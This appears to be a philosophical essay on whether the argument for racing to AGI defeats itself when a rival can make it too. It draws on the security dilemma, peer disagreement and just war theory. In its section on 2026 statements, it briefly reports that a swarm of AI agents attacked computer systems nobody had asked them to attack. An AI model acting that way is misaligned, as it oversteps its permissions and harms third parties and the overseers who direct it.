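# The symmetry objection to racing because a rival is racing

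## What is the argument for racing, and how does a rival turn it round?

The racing argument is a lesser-evil argument for building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) quickly. Its supporters grant that haste is dangerous but hold that a rival would build the technology anyway, and that the rival's victory would be worse. Most versions come from the United States and concern China. The symmetry objection is that the rival can make the same argument about us, so the argument justifies racing for both sides or for neither.

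In this debate, racing means developing AI mainly to reach a powerful form of it before a rival does, accepting less safety for more speed. A country can therefore build a lot of AI for its hospitals, or even its army, without racing. The powerful forms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is at least as able as skilled people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence, which is far more able than they are. The main danger that both supporters and critics of racing have in mind is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they built.

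### The premises

Advocates seldom set the argument out in steps. Two of its critics did so for them: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, traced it to four assumptions. Their list leaves out the comparison of evils that the conclusion needs. With that comparison in the third place, the argument runs:

1. AGI or superintelligence is feasible soon.
2. Whoever gets it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others.
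3. The rival's victory would be worse than the risks of racing.
4. The rival is racing or will race.
5. So we should race.

Premise 2 gives the race an end point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there is no GDP race, because a country that falls behind in wealth can catch up later, whereas a country under another's domination may never get the chance. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which could fail because the rival's victory would be less bad than advocates fear or because the race is more dangerous than they admit. Advocates also shift between two meanings of "worse" in this premise: worse for our own country, which makes the argument one of self-interest, and worse for the world, which makes it a moral argument.

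Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest defence of the premises in *The free world must prevail* (2024), part of his *Situational Awareness* series. He imagines superintelligence as billions of automated scientists who make a century of military progress in under a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He expects a lead of a year or more in superintelligence to be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, since better sensors might find its submarines and tiny drones might disable its missiles. But the political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligence.

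To support premise 3, Aschenbrenner describes a dictator whose police and soldiers are all obedient machines, so that neither a coup nor a rebellion can ever remove him. He calls the risks of racing extreme, but argues that a lead is itself a safety measure, because a country two years ahead can pause for six months to make its systems safe and a country two months ahead can't.

### Who has made it, and who has moved

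The argument had reached the U.S. government by 2024. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and declared it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect these statements along with a blunter one from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which said the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win and the West would not.

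The heads of the leading companies used similar language. In July 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI published a newspaper article under the line "A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one". The same year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that democracies should use AI "to achieve robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticises both pieces, among other texts. In January 2025, Amodei argued for keeping advanced chips from China because the United States and its allies might then take "a commanding and long-lasting lead" (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important*).

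Both men changed their position in 2026, though by less than the headlines suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace". His two reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Faster progress makes premise 1 easier to believe, but agents that ignore their instructions make racing look worse and so weaken premise 3.

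Amodei changed his position on China much less. His plan puts coordination with authoritarian governments third, after placing outside inspectors in each company and setting common standards among democracies. In the same essay he asks Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei was willing to back a pause by December, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

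Altman has shifted in the same way. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he suggested Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. In November he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but they also wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. So both executives now prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither has proposed that the United States hold back while China goes ahead. In practice, the argument for racing is mostly a refusal to hold back alone.

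The White House did not change its position. Trump replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and treated the calls for a slowdown as a conspiracy that helps China, according to Hsiao (2026), *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

### The argument as seen from Beijing

Swapping the names of the two countries produces the rival's version.

| | American version | Chinese version | Does it carry over? |
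|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Powerful AI is feasible soon | The same | Unchanged |
| 2 | Whoever gets it first may dominate all others | The same | Unchanged |
| 3 | China's victory would be worse than the risks of racing | An American victory would be worse than the risks of racing | Yes, if "worse" means worse for one's own country; no, if it means worse for the world |
| 4 | China is racing or will race | The United States is racing or will race | No: each is a separate claim of fact |
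| 5 | So the United States should race | So China should race | Only if racing would give China a real chance of winning |

A rival can use the self-interested form of premise 3 just as well. No state wants to live at another's mercy, and the United States and China could each be right that the other's victory would be terrible for it.

The moral form differs because it ranks outcomes by how good they are for the world. A race can end in victory for one's own side, victory for the rival, or a catastrophe such as war or loss of control. If the catastrophe is no better than the rival's victory, racing can improve on the rival's victory only if one's own victory would be better. An American who asserts the moral premise must therefore rank an American victory above a Chinese one, and a Chinese advocate must rank them the other way. At most one of them can be right, and both could be wrong, for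 instance if domination by anyone is about equally bad. Katzke and Futerman lend some support to that possibility when they argue that an American superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States.

Premise 4 is better supported when a Chinese advocate makes the argument. Aschenbrenner advised his readers to assume an all-out Chinese effort to reach superintelligence, but he did not report that one was under way. He wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found no clear sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they warned that it might feel compelled to try if talk of a race took hold. A Chinese advocate does not have to assume that the United States intends to race, because he can quote the Commission,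 the title of the Action Plan and the president.

Chinese officials and commentators do read American statements this way. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei admitted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. These remarks are versions of premises 3 and 4. Nobody in that coverage concluded that China should race to superintelligence, and Forlini reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the American alarm as "fear-mongering". China could make the mirror-image argument, but these remarks don't show that its government has adopted it.

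The last step of the argument also has a gap, because "So we should race" follows only if racing would improve our chances of winning, and that depends on where a country stands at the start. Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. If he is wrong, the first four premises still give the Chinese government a reason to act, but by sabotage or attack rather than by racing. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly ended up fighting.

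The claim that a lead improves safety holds up worst when the rival makes the same argument, because two countries can't both be two years ahead. If each accepts the argument and tries to take the lead, the likely result is the close race that Aschenbrenner himself considers most dangerous. The "risks of racing" in premise 3 therefore depend on whether the rival has also decided to race, so a country can't treat them as fixed when making its own decision.

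### The security dilemma

International relations scholars call this pattern the security dilemma. What one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe, so the other responds in kind. John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, named it in 1950. He argued that groups with no higher authority over them must worry about attack. They gather power to escape the power of others, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues. The English historian Herbert Butterfield described the same problem at about the same time, focusing on its psychology. He argued that a government feels its own fear vividly but cannot grasp the other side's fear of it, and knows that its own intentions are harmless, so it takes the rival's precautions as evidence of malice. Butterfield thought this could lead to a great war between two powers that both wanted to avoid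 one.

The idea fits here because neither account requires a state with bad intentions. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world might set off an intense security dilemma. Premise 2 makes the AI case severe. A state that digs trenches becomes safer without threatening others much, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage can by definition use it against everyone else, whatever it promises about its intentions.

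Some advocates of racing recognize that each side's racing gives the other a reason to race. In February 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. He was arguing for export controls, which he hoped would prevent a tie, but those controls give China another reason for fear.

### Two states with the same numbers

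Katzke and Futerman use a small example to show how the reasoning becomes circular. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts its chance of losing control at 10% if it builds. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build, after which China either loses control or dominates. The United States considers those outcomes equally bad. By its estimates, refraining is twice as likely as building to end in disaster, so it builds.

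Katzke and Futerman do the calculation only for the United States. With the same figures, China would face a 10% chance of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that the United States will build if China refrains. Since 10% is the smaller risk, China would build too.

The American estimate of 20% should therefore have been close to 100%, because a China that reasons this way, and can't see whether the United States has held back, will build for certain. The Chinese estimate was too low by the same amount. Correcting the estimates doesn't calm either side, because refraining now looks like near-certain disaster instead of a one-in-five chance of it.

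Building has also become riskier, because the 10% figure applies only if the state that builds finishes first. Suppose both build and each is equally likely to win. Half the time the United States finishes first and runs its 10% risk. The other half China finishes first, which the United States counts as a disaster whatever follows. Its total risk is therefore 5% plus 50%, or 55%, and China's is the same. Each still prefers 55% to the 100% it would face if it alone refrained, although under the example's assumptions neither would face any risk if both refrained.

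The example assumes that domination is at least as bad as loss of control, which some people have denied. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. His view matters if there is only a 20% chance that China will build when the United States holds back. In that case, if China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the United States should build only if it thinks Chinese domination is at least 44% as bad as loss of control. If China is 100% certain to build, this objection has almost no force, because the 10% risk will be run anyway. Even a state that thinks domination is a fairly mild harm then has some reason to build first.

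The state has that reason to race only if racing doesn't raise the 10% chance of losing control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would raise it by drawing effort away from research on control. If a state thinks domination by its rival is one-fifth as bad as losing control, it does better to drop out once competition would push the chance of losing control above 20%, even if the rival is certain to build.

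The outcome in the example depends on what each side can see. If China could observe that the United States had refrained, its 20% would fall to zero, a 10% risk would no longer be worth running, and China would refrain too. This is why Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a problem of trust.

### Three questions

The symmetry objection combines three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the racing argument is unsound. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and it isn't obvious that a rival's ability to repeat the argument affects either. The second is whether the argument defeats itself. In the example, neither state miscalculates once it has corrected its estimate, yet both end at 55% when zero was possible, so the reasoning may be correct for each state and still ruinous for the two together. The third is what would break the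 symmetry. A difference between the two countries might make the moral form of premise 3 true for only one of them. Or some act or agreement might lower each side's estimate of what the other will do, which could work even if the countries were exactly alike.

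## Does it refute an argument that the rival can make it too?

Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who else can use the same words. Suppose money has gone missing from an office, and Maria and Tom each tell the manager, "The other one took it, so don't believe their denials." If Tom took the money, Maria's argument is sound and Tom's isn't, even though their words are identical.

Likewise, the racing argument's claim that "our rival's victory would be worse than the risks of racing" is about China when an American makes it and about the United States when a Chinese official makes it. One version can be true and the other false, so the shared wording alone doesn't show that the argument justifies both sides or neither.

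Still, a manager who knows only that Maria and Tom accuse each other has no reason to believe her. Her argument is sound, but it won't persuade the manager until she produces something Tom can't match, such as a camera recording. An American who wants to convince a neutral country that the United States should win is in much the same position.

### One argument about safety and one about the world

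Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the self-interested version of the racing argument from the moral one, which counts everyone's interests equally wherever they live. "Impartial" is a clearer name for the moral version, because governments often regard protecting their own citizens as a moral duty too.

The self-interested version of the argument can be sound for both countries at once, just as two chess players can each have good reason to attack. If a critic objects that the argument justifies either both sides or neither, an advocate can accept that it justifies both.

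Someone who gives that answer can't complain that China does wrong by racing, or ask other countries for help on the ground that the American side is better. He must also expect China to race, since he has agreed that it has good reason to.

The appeal to a government's duty has a similar limit. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case both do their duty by trying to win, but neither may endanger other people to do so. A race to superintelligence exposes people in every other country, without their consent, to the risk that humans lose control of it. A government's duty to its own citizens can justify racing only if it also permits imposing that risk on everyone else, and it is hard to see how it could without some impartial reason.

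Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the argument for racing fails even when it appeals only to a country's self-interest. They focus on that version because it assumes less, and they hold that the same objections defeat the moral version. If they are right, the argument is unsound for both countries because of the dangers of racing, whether or not the rival can make it too.

The impartial version of the argument can be sound for at most one side, but its advocate can still claim that it is sound for his own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sketch a case he might make, that liberal democracies are less likely to abuse a decisive strategic advantage, since they might leave other countries mostly alone or spread liberal democracy to them. The form of the argument doesn't settle whether that is true of the actual governments, which depends on their particular differences.

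### Being right and having good reason

The word "justified" is also ambiguous, in the same way that "wrong" is. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out several senses of "wrong" that the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if a person who knew every fact that matters morally would be acting wrongly, in the ordinary sense, by doing it. To find out whether it is wrong in the evidence-relative sense, we suppose instead that the person believes whatever the evidence strongly supports, and that these beliefs are true, and ask whether the act would then be wrong. Parfit's belief-relative sense takes the agent's beliefs as they are, however foolish.

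Two trustees of a charity might each receive convincing bank records that appear to show the other stealing from it. Each then tries to take sole control of the accounts to protect the charity. Both trustees are doing what their evidence supports. But if one set of records is genuine and the other is forged, the facts justify only the trustee with the genuine records, and if both sets are forged, the facts justify neither trustee.

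An American official may have spent a career studying political repression in China, and a Chinese official may have spent one studying American wars. Each could have good evidence that the world would be worse off if the other's country dominated it. The facts justify at most one of them in racing for the world's sake, yet the evidence may justify both. (Whether the one whom the evidence misled has acted wrongly, and merely has an excuse, is an old question in the ethics of war.)

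Officials have to decide on their evidence, so only the evidence-relative sense can guide them. It also makes the symmetry objection stronger. If one trustee learns that the other holds records as convincing as her own, she has new evidence and ought to wonder whether hers are the forgeries. Likewise, part of the American official's evidence is that informed people in China are as sure of the opposite conclusion as she is of hers.

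### How much should the rival's certainty count?

Philosophers have studied this question as the problem of peer disagreement. An epistemic peer is someone about as likely as you are to judge a matter correctly. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. They have equally good track records, and neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks each should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

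Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this "equal weight view" with a horse race. You think horse A won, and a friend whose eyesight you consider as good as yours thinks horse B did. If you could reasonably stay 70% sure that you were right, then after many such disagreements you could conclude, without checking a single result, that you had been right in most of them and were therefore the better judge. Elga calls that absurd. A strategist in Washington would make the same error by counting every disagreement with Beijing as a Chinese mistake and then citing the count as proof of poor Chinese judgment.

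Christensen's later paper *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* turns the point into a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led you to your own opinion on a question when deciding how much another person's opinion on it should move you. It rules out saying, "They think their victory would be good for the world, but it wouldn't be, so we can ignore them."

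The main opponent here is Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. In his example, the evidence supports 20% confidence in a claim. One person reads it correctly and arrives at 20%, while a peer misreads it and arrives at 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that their original evidence would then no longer matter, and he denies that the person who read it correctly must move as far as the one who misread it. Similarly, if the historical record shows that one government in the race would abuse its dominance far more than the other, that record still counts after the other side has misread it.

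That seems right, but it gives an official less help than she might hope, because the person who misread the evidence also thinks he read it correctly. Kelly's view favors whichever side was right but gives neither side a way to find out which it was. Christensen adds that the person who read the evidence correctly now has further evidence, her peer's dissent, and that although this evidence happens to be misleading, following it isn't a failure of reason.

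In another of Kelly's cases, two peers misjudge evidence that supports only 30% confidence in a claim, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. If they split the difference, they settle on 80%, and the equal weight view seems to imply that the result is reasonable even though neither has given the other a new reason. Officials in one capital who read the same briefings can reassure each other in the same way, which should worry anyone who takes comfort from their consensus.

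Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. Justin defends the conciliatory view in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, but reports that it has drawn such severe criticism that someone has already written its obituary. The disagreement is partly about how much to adjust one's confidence. Kelly himself grants that it is "not implausible" for even the correct reader to become somewhat less sure.

### Is the rival a peer?

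All of this assumes that the two sides are peers, and King, in *Disagreement*, asks how often the people who disagree with us are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, attention, distractions, biases and intellectual virtues as the factors that matter to whether people are peers. Two people can be peers without matching on every factor. For example, a Chinese official may know more about how Beijing makes decisions, and an American official more about Washington.

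An American will probably answer that the Chinese side isn't a peer, because its government controls what people may read and punishes them for dissent. Elga's version of equal weight allows this reply. Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and that if you disagreed on a hot day there would be an 80% chance that she was mistaken. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. Censorship could likewise be a reason to expect the Chinese side to be mistaken. An American can know about the censorship without assuming that a Chinese victory would be worse, so the reply satisfies Independence.

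Censorship also makes testimony less informative. If an official has to praise his government's intentions whatever he thinks of them, his praise is hardly evidence of what he believes, let alone of what is true.

The reply is a good one, but it works better against Chinese opinions about China than against Chinese opinions about the United States, whose failings censors in Beijing have no reason to hide, although they may well exaggerate them. Americans don't see everything either. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the talk of a race comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. A symposium introduction in Syndicate warns more generally that people who stand firm by calling their opponents "systematically misled" risk being merely dogmatic.

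Open debate is an advantage only to a government that listens to it. Christensen's *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (2014) begins with John Stuart Mill's complaint that everyone admits to being fallible but "few think it necessary to take any precautions against their own fallibility". A president who treats calls for a slowdown as a conspiracy isn't using his country's free press as a precaution against his own mistakes.

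Elga offers another way to deny that the rival is a peer, without mentioning censorship. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and whether rights figure prominently in ethics. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of these connected questions, so she has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is. Elga allows Ann to stay confident, and to become more confident when Beth disagrees if Beth has been wrong often enough. American and Chinese officials are likely to disagree about many connected questions too, including elections, order and individual rights.

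This may be the best defence of the American's confidence, but the Chinese official can use it too. It is also hard to reconcile with Independence. If her beliefs about elections and rights are her reasons for thinking a Chinese victory would be worse, then they are part of the reasoning that Christensen tells her to set aside. Once she does, she may have little left to judge her rival's reliability by. How far her confidence should fall depends heavily on how much she has to set aside, and there is no agreement on how much that is.

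She could get a better check by asking informed people in countries that will win nothing from the race. They have interests too, but they don't have the same motive to flatter Washington or Beijing. If most of them thought an American victory would be better for the world, the American side would have evidence like Maria's camera recording.

### Doubting one's own side

An official can have reason for doubt even if her rival isn't her peer, or if she has no rival. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that makes people worse at algebra but leaves them feeling clear-headed. He knows there is a 50% chance that he took the drug rather than a placebo. He should trust his algebra less than usual, even if nobody disagrees with him. A bystander who knows that Christensen may have taken the drug has no reason to doubt their own answer.

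National loyalty may work like that drug. It can distort people's judgment without their noticing, and it affects the very question of whether the world would be better off if their own side won. Christensen gives milder examples of the same tendency, such as professors who vastly overrate their teaching and a parent who can't understand why her son isn't first violin.

*The Damocles Delusion* offers some direct evidence about governments, drawing on experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the writings of American policymakers during the Cold War. It concludes that feeling powerful makes people see larger threats, because it leads them to rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs. This suggests that in a race between the two most powerful countries in the world, leaders on each side may overestimate the danger from the other and so find the racing argument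 more convincing than it is.

Imagining how things look from the other capital is a natural but unreliable remedy. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, warns that taking the other side's perspective carries risks. Kai Quek, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger tested the idea with experiments in both countries in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024) and found that the effects depended on what people already believed. Someone already convinced that the rival is hostile may just imagine a hostile mind more vividly. It may be safer for her to assume that some bias remains and to hold her conclusion less firmly.

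### When doubt changes the decision

A person can suspend judgment about a belief but not about an action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor who can't decide whether to operate has, for now, decided not to. A government that holds back from racing has also made a choice, with its own risks, so doubt alone doesn't favor restraint. The doubt matters only if it is large enough to change which option looks better.

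Christensen's example of two doctors shows how it could. Two equally able doctors examine a dying patient whose illness has two possible explanations. One doctor is 65% confident in theory A, and the other is 65% confident in theory B. The theories call for different treatments, and the treatment for A is excruciating. At 65%, the first doctor should prescribe it, because it gives the patient the better chance of living. If she gives her colleague's view equal weight, her confidence in A falls to 50%. Assuming that each treatment works equally well against its own disease, the patient's chances are then the same either way, so she should not prescribe the treatment for A, because of the pain.

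In the AI race, the added risk of losing control corresponds to the pain. Suppose an American official cares only about what is best for the world. She scores the better of the two victories at 100, the worse at 20 and loss of control at 0. If her country holds back, she expects a 30% chance of an American victory, a 60% chance of a Chinese one and a 10% chance of losing control. If it races, she puts those chances at 60%, 20% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values.

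Suppose she is 90% confident that an American victory would be better. An American victory is then worth 92 to her (90% of 100 plus 10% of 20), and a Chinese victory is worth 28. Racing scores 60.8 and holding back scores 44.4, so she favors racing.

Now she meets a Chinese official who is as well informed as she is and 90% confident of the opposite. If she gives his view equal weight, her confidence falls to 50%. A victory by either side is now worth 60 to her, so her choice depends only on which option is more likely to keep humans in control. Holding back gives a 90% chance of that and an expected value of 54, while racing gives an 80% chance and an expected value of 48. She therefore switches from racing to holding back, although she has learned nothing new about China's plans or the dangers of AI.

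She might fall only to 70% if she sides with Kelly, or if she discounts the Chinese official's view because of censorship. The last column below shows what happens if racing is also more dangerous than she thought, with a 30% chance of losing control and only a 50% chance of an American victory.

| Her confidence that an American victory is better | Hold back | Race, 20% risk of losing control | Race, 30% risk of losing control |
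|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44.4 | 60.8 | 51.6 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 54.4 | 46.8 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 48.0 | 42.0 |

With a 20% risk, she should race if her confidence is above about 61%, and with a 30% risk, she needs more than 75%. The more dangerous the race, the surer she has to be that her side deserves to win it. People in the debate take risks of this size seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

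Advocates of racing may object that this kind of humility lets the less humble side win, because an American official who doubts herself and holds back will lose to a Chinese counterpart who doesn't. But the objection assumes that a Chinese victory would be worse for the world than an American one, and at 50% confidence she no longer has grounds for thinking so. If she still thinks it would be much worse, her confidence isn't 50%. She might fairly count her government's willingness to doubt itself in its favor, provided that the government sometimes acts on the doubt.

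The self-interested version of the argument is much harder to weaken in this way. The two sides can both be right to fear for their own countries, so neither side's certainty gives the other a reason for doubt. Bias may have inflated both fears, but each government could correct for its bias and still have good reason to fear the other.

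## What if both sides believe their cause is just?

Two governments can each have good evidence for racing even though at least one of them is wrong about which victory would be better for the world. Theologians and lawyers have argued about a similar situation in war for almost five centuries. Just war theory, which grew out of the work of Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, holds that a just war needs a lawful authority, a just cause and proper conduct. If the only just cause is a wrong that the other side has done, it seems that at most one side can have a just cause, though rulers on both sides usually think they do.

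### A reason that either side could give

A version of the symmetry objection appears in a lecture of 1539. Francisco de Victoria (also spelled Vitoria), a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, asked whether the law of war could justify Spain's seizure of land in the Americas. *The Second Relectio* denies that a ruler may go to war to extend his empire, because otherwise "each of the two belligerents might have an equally just cause". Both sides would then be innocent, and it is wrong to kill the innocent. But soldiers in a just war may kill the enemy. Extending an empire can't be a just cause, because treating it as one leads to this contradiction.

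Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit who taught two generations later, used the same test. He ruled out ambition and avarice as causes of war because any state could invoke them, according to *The Law of War in Francisco Suárez* (Macedo, 2012). He called the idea that two contrary rights could both be just *absurdissimum*, or most absurd, as quoted in *Francisco Suárez, Theory of War* (Faraco, 2025).

A rival can use the self-interested version of the racing argument just as well. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates speak of preventing a rival's advantage, not of expansion or hegemony. That aim sounds better than conquest, but any state can claim to have it.

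Still, the contradiction Victoria finds arises only because war involves killing people who have a right not to be killed. Two drug companies can, without contradiction, both have good reason to be the first to cure a disease. His test therefore counts against racing only if racing, or winning, wrongs somebody.

### Errors that nobody could have corrected

Victoria thought that a war can't be just on both sides "apart from ignorance". Where there is ignorance, the side with the better claim fights a just war and the other side may have an excuse. An excuse is a reason not to blame someone for a wrong act. It is complete if the ignorance is invincible, meaning that the person could not have corrected the error with reasonable effort.

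Suppose a king fights to keep a province he inherited under a deed that nobody alive knows is forged. His war is unjust, but he isn't to blame for it. If his archivist had warned him about the deed and he had refused to look into it, he would be to blame, even if he sincerely believed the province was his.

Victoria argues that a ruler's sincere belief in his cause isn't enough to make a war just. Princes "nearly always think theirs is a just cause", so if belief were enough, a great many wars would be just on both sides. He requires a ruler to examine the cause with great care and listen to the people who oppose the war. The ruler should consult wise people who speak freely and without anger or greed, rather than rely on his own judgment or that of a few. Everyone on the ruler's council has the same duty to examine the cause, and shares the blame for an unjust war that they could have prevented.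 Ordinary subjects may usually trust their rulers unless the war is obviously unjust, partly because nobody would listen to their objections.

In an AI race, invincible ignorance is most likely to concern the rival's secret plans, because the rival is working to hide them. When American and British scientists were working on the first atomic bomb in 1942, they feared that Germany would build one first, and they could not rule it out. By the end of 1944, captured papers had shown Allied investigators that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody followed him. There may have been other reasons to continue, but ignorance about Germany no longer excused it.

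The belief that China is racing to superintelligence is easier to check than the fear of a German bomb was in 1942. Rendall and colleagues describe the idea that a race is already under way as a "narrative" that has taken hold in the United States. If the American government acted on that narrative without asking its own intelligence agencies for evidence, Victoria wouldn't excuse it for being wrong.

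A government would find it even harder to plead ignorance of the danger of losing control. Katzke and Futerman observe that the racing argument assumes states are well informed, since a state that didn't know what superintelligence could do would have no motive to race for it. A government that has studied the technology closely enough to expect it to bring world domination can hardly claim to have missed the warnings.

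Each government would therefore have to inquire seriously before it raced. It would have to look for evidence both that the rival is racing and that it is not, listen to citizens who oppose racing, and ask the rival to explain its fears. The heads of AI companies who advise a government would count as members of the council and have a duty to examine the cause, although their financial interest makes them poor examples of the disinterested advisers Victoria wanted.

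If Chinese officials are wrong about American intentions because they have silenced the people who could have corrected them, they can't call their ignorance invincible, and neither can an American president who ignores his critics.

Victoria also considered what rulers should do when an inquiry leaves them in doubt. If one prince lawfully possesses a disputed province, the other may not attack him for it. If nobody possesses it and one claimant offers to divide it or compromise, the other must accept, even if he is strong enough to take all of it. Nobody possesses superintelligence yet, so the rule about compromise is the closer analogy. It suggests that a government unsure whether its own victory would be better for the world should accept a fair offer of mutual restraint, even if it expects to win the race. But Victoria assumed that the claimants could divide the province and would keep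 the bargain, and neither assumption is safe with AI.

### How sure must a government be?

Suárez was more permissive about doubtful causes than most of the tradition. In his 2026 First Things essay *Does Just War Doctrine Require Moral Certainty?*, the Catholic philosopher Edward Feser explains that Suárez thought a war could be defensible if it was probably just. Robert Bellarmine, Alphonsus Liguori and later Catholic writers instead required moral certainty, and their view soon prevailed. Moral certainty is roughly the certainty beyond reasonable doubt that a jury needs to convict.

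Feser's other example is a hunter who wants to shoot into bushes. If he thinks it only probable that nobody is behind them, he does wrong by shooting, even if he hits no one. Feser was writing about the American war on Iran, which some Catholics had defended while admitting that its justice was debatable. He argued that if its justice was debatable, they should have opposed the war.

The choice between these standards could decide whether an official should race. In the last section's example, she should race if she is more than about 61% confident that her own side's victory would be better. This test is close to Suárez's view, and two officials with different evidence could both pass it. Under a standard of moral certainty, even the 90% confidence she started with might not be enough.

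An advocate of racing can reply that the hunter loses only his dinner if he doesn't shoot, while a state that holds back might lose its freedom, so the state shouldn't need certainty to race if it doesn't need certainty to hold back. The tradition's answer is that we are more responsible for the harm we do than for the harm we fail to prevent. The hunter must not kill a stranger, even if shooting might also have saved someone from a bear. Much of the disagreement about racing under uncertainty is about whether to accept this distinction. People who accept racing as a lesser evil may reject it, since they care about which outcome is worse.

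It also matters what has to be certain. Feser (2026), in *Misunderstanding the “just cause” condition of just war doctrine*, discusses an objection from readers who think that only the just cause has to be certain. They find the condition easy to meet, since it is surely good to liberate an oppressed people or to keep nuclear weapons from an oppressive government. An advocate of racing could say the same about preventing a global dictatorship. Hardly anyone doubts that this aim is good, but being certain of it doesn't resolve people's doubts about whether racing would achieve it and what else racing would cause.

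### Equal treatment without equal justice

Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford while England was at war with Spain, rejected the idea that war is a punishment for wrongdoing. He saw it as a duel between equals in which each side needs only a plausible claim, as Panizza (2005) explains in *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli*. Two people can likewise go to court with plausible claims, and nobody calls the loser unjust for having argued the case. Gentili also thought that people see justice too dimly to know who is right in most wars, so it was better to assume, as a general rule, that both sides were.

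On this view, the United States and China could both race with a clear conscience if each had a plausible fear of the other. But a court has a judge who listens to the arguments before deciding, whereas Gentili left the decision to victory. The winner of a race to superintelligence would be the country that could build it faster, which is very little reason to think that country should dominate the other.

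The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave a more careful answer in 1625 by separating several senses of "just". Panizza reports that he agreed with Victoria that a war can't be just in its cause on both sides, because there can't be both a right to do something and a right to prevent it. If I have a right to cross a bridge, you have no right to stop me. But people may fight for an unjust cause without being guilty, since "many things are done without right and yet without guilt" when ignorance is unavoidable. A war may also count as just for either side in its legal effects, such as who owns captured goods.

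Grotius's distinction helps show that two countries can both have a right to build powerful AI without contradiction, just as two people can both have a right to run towards the same bridge. But they can't both have a right to dominate each other, because one country's right to dominate would leave the other with no right to resist.

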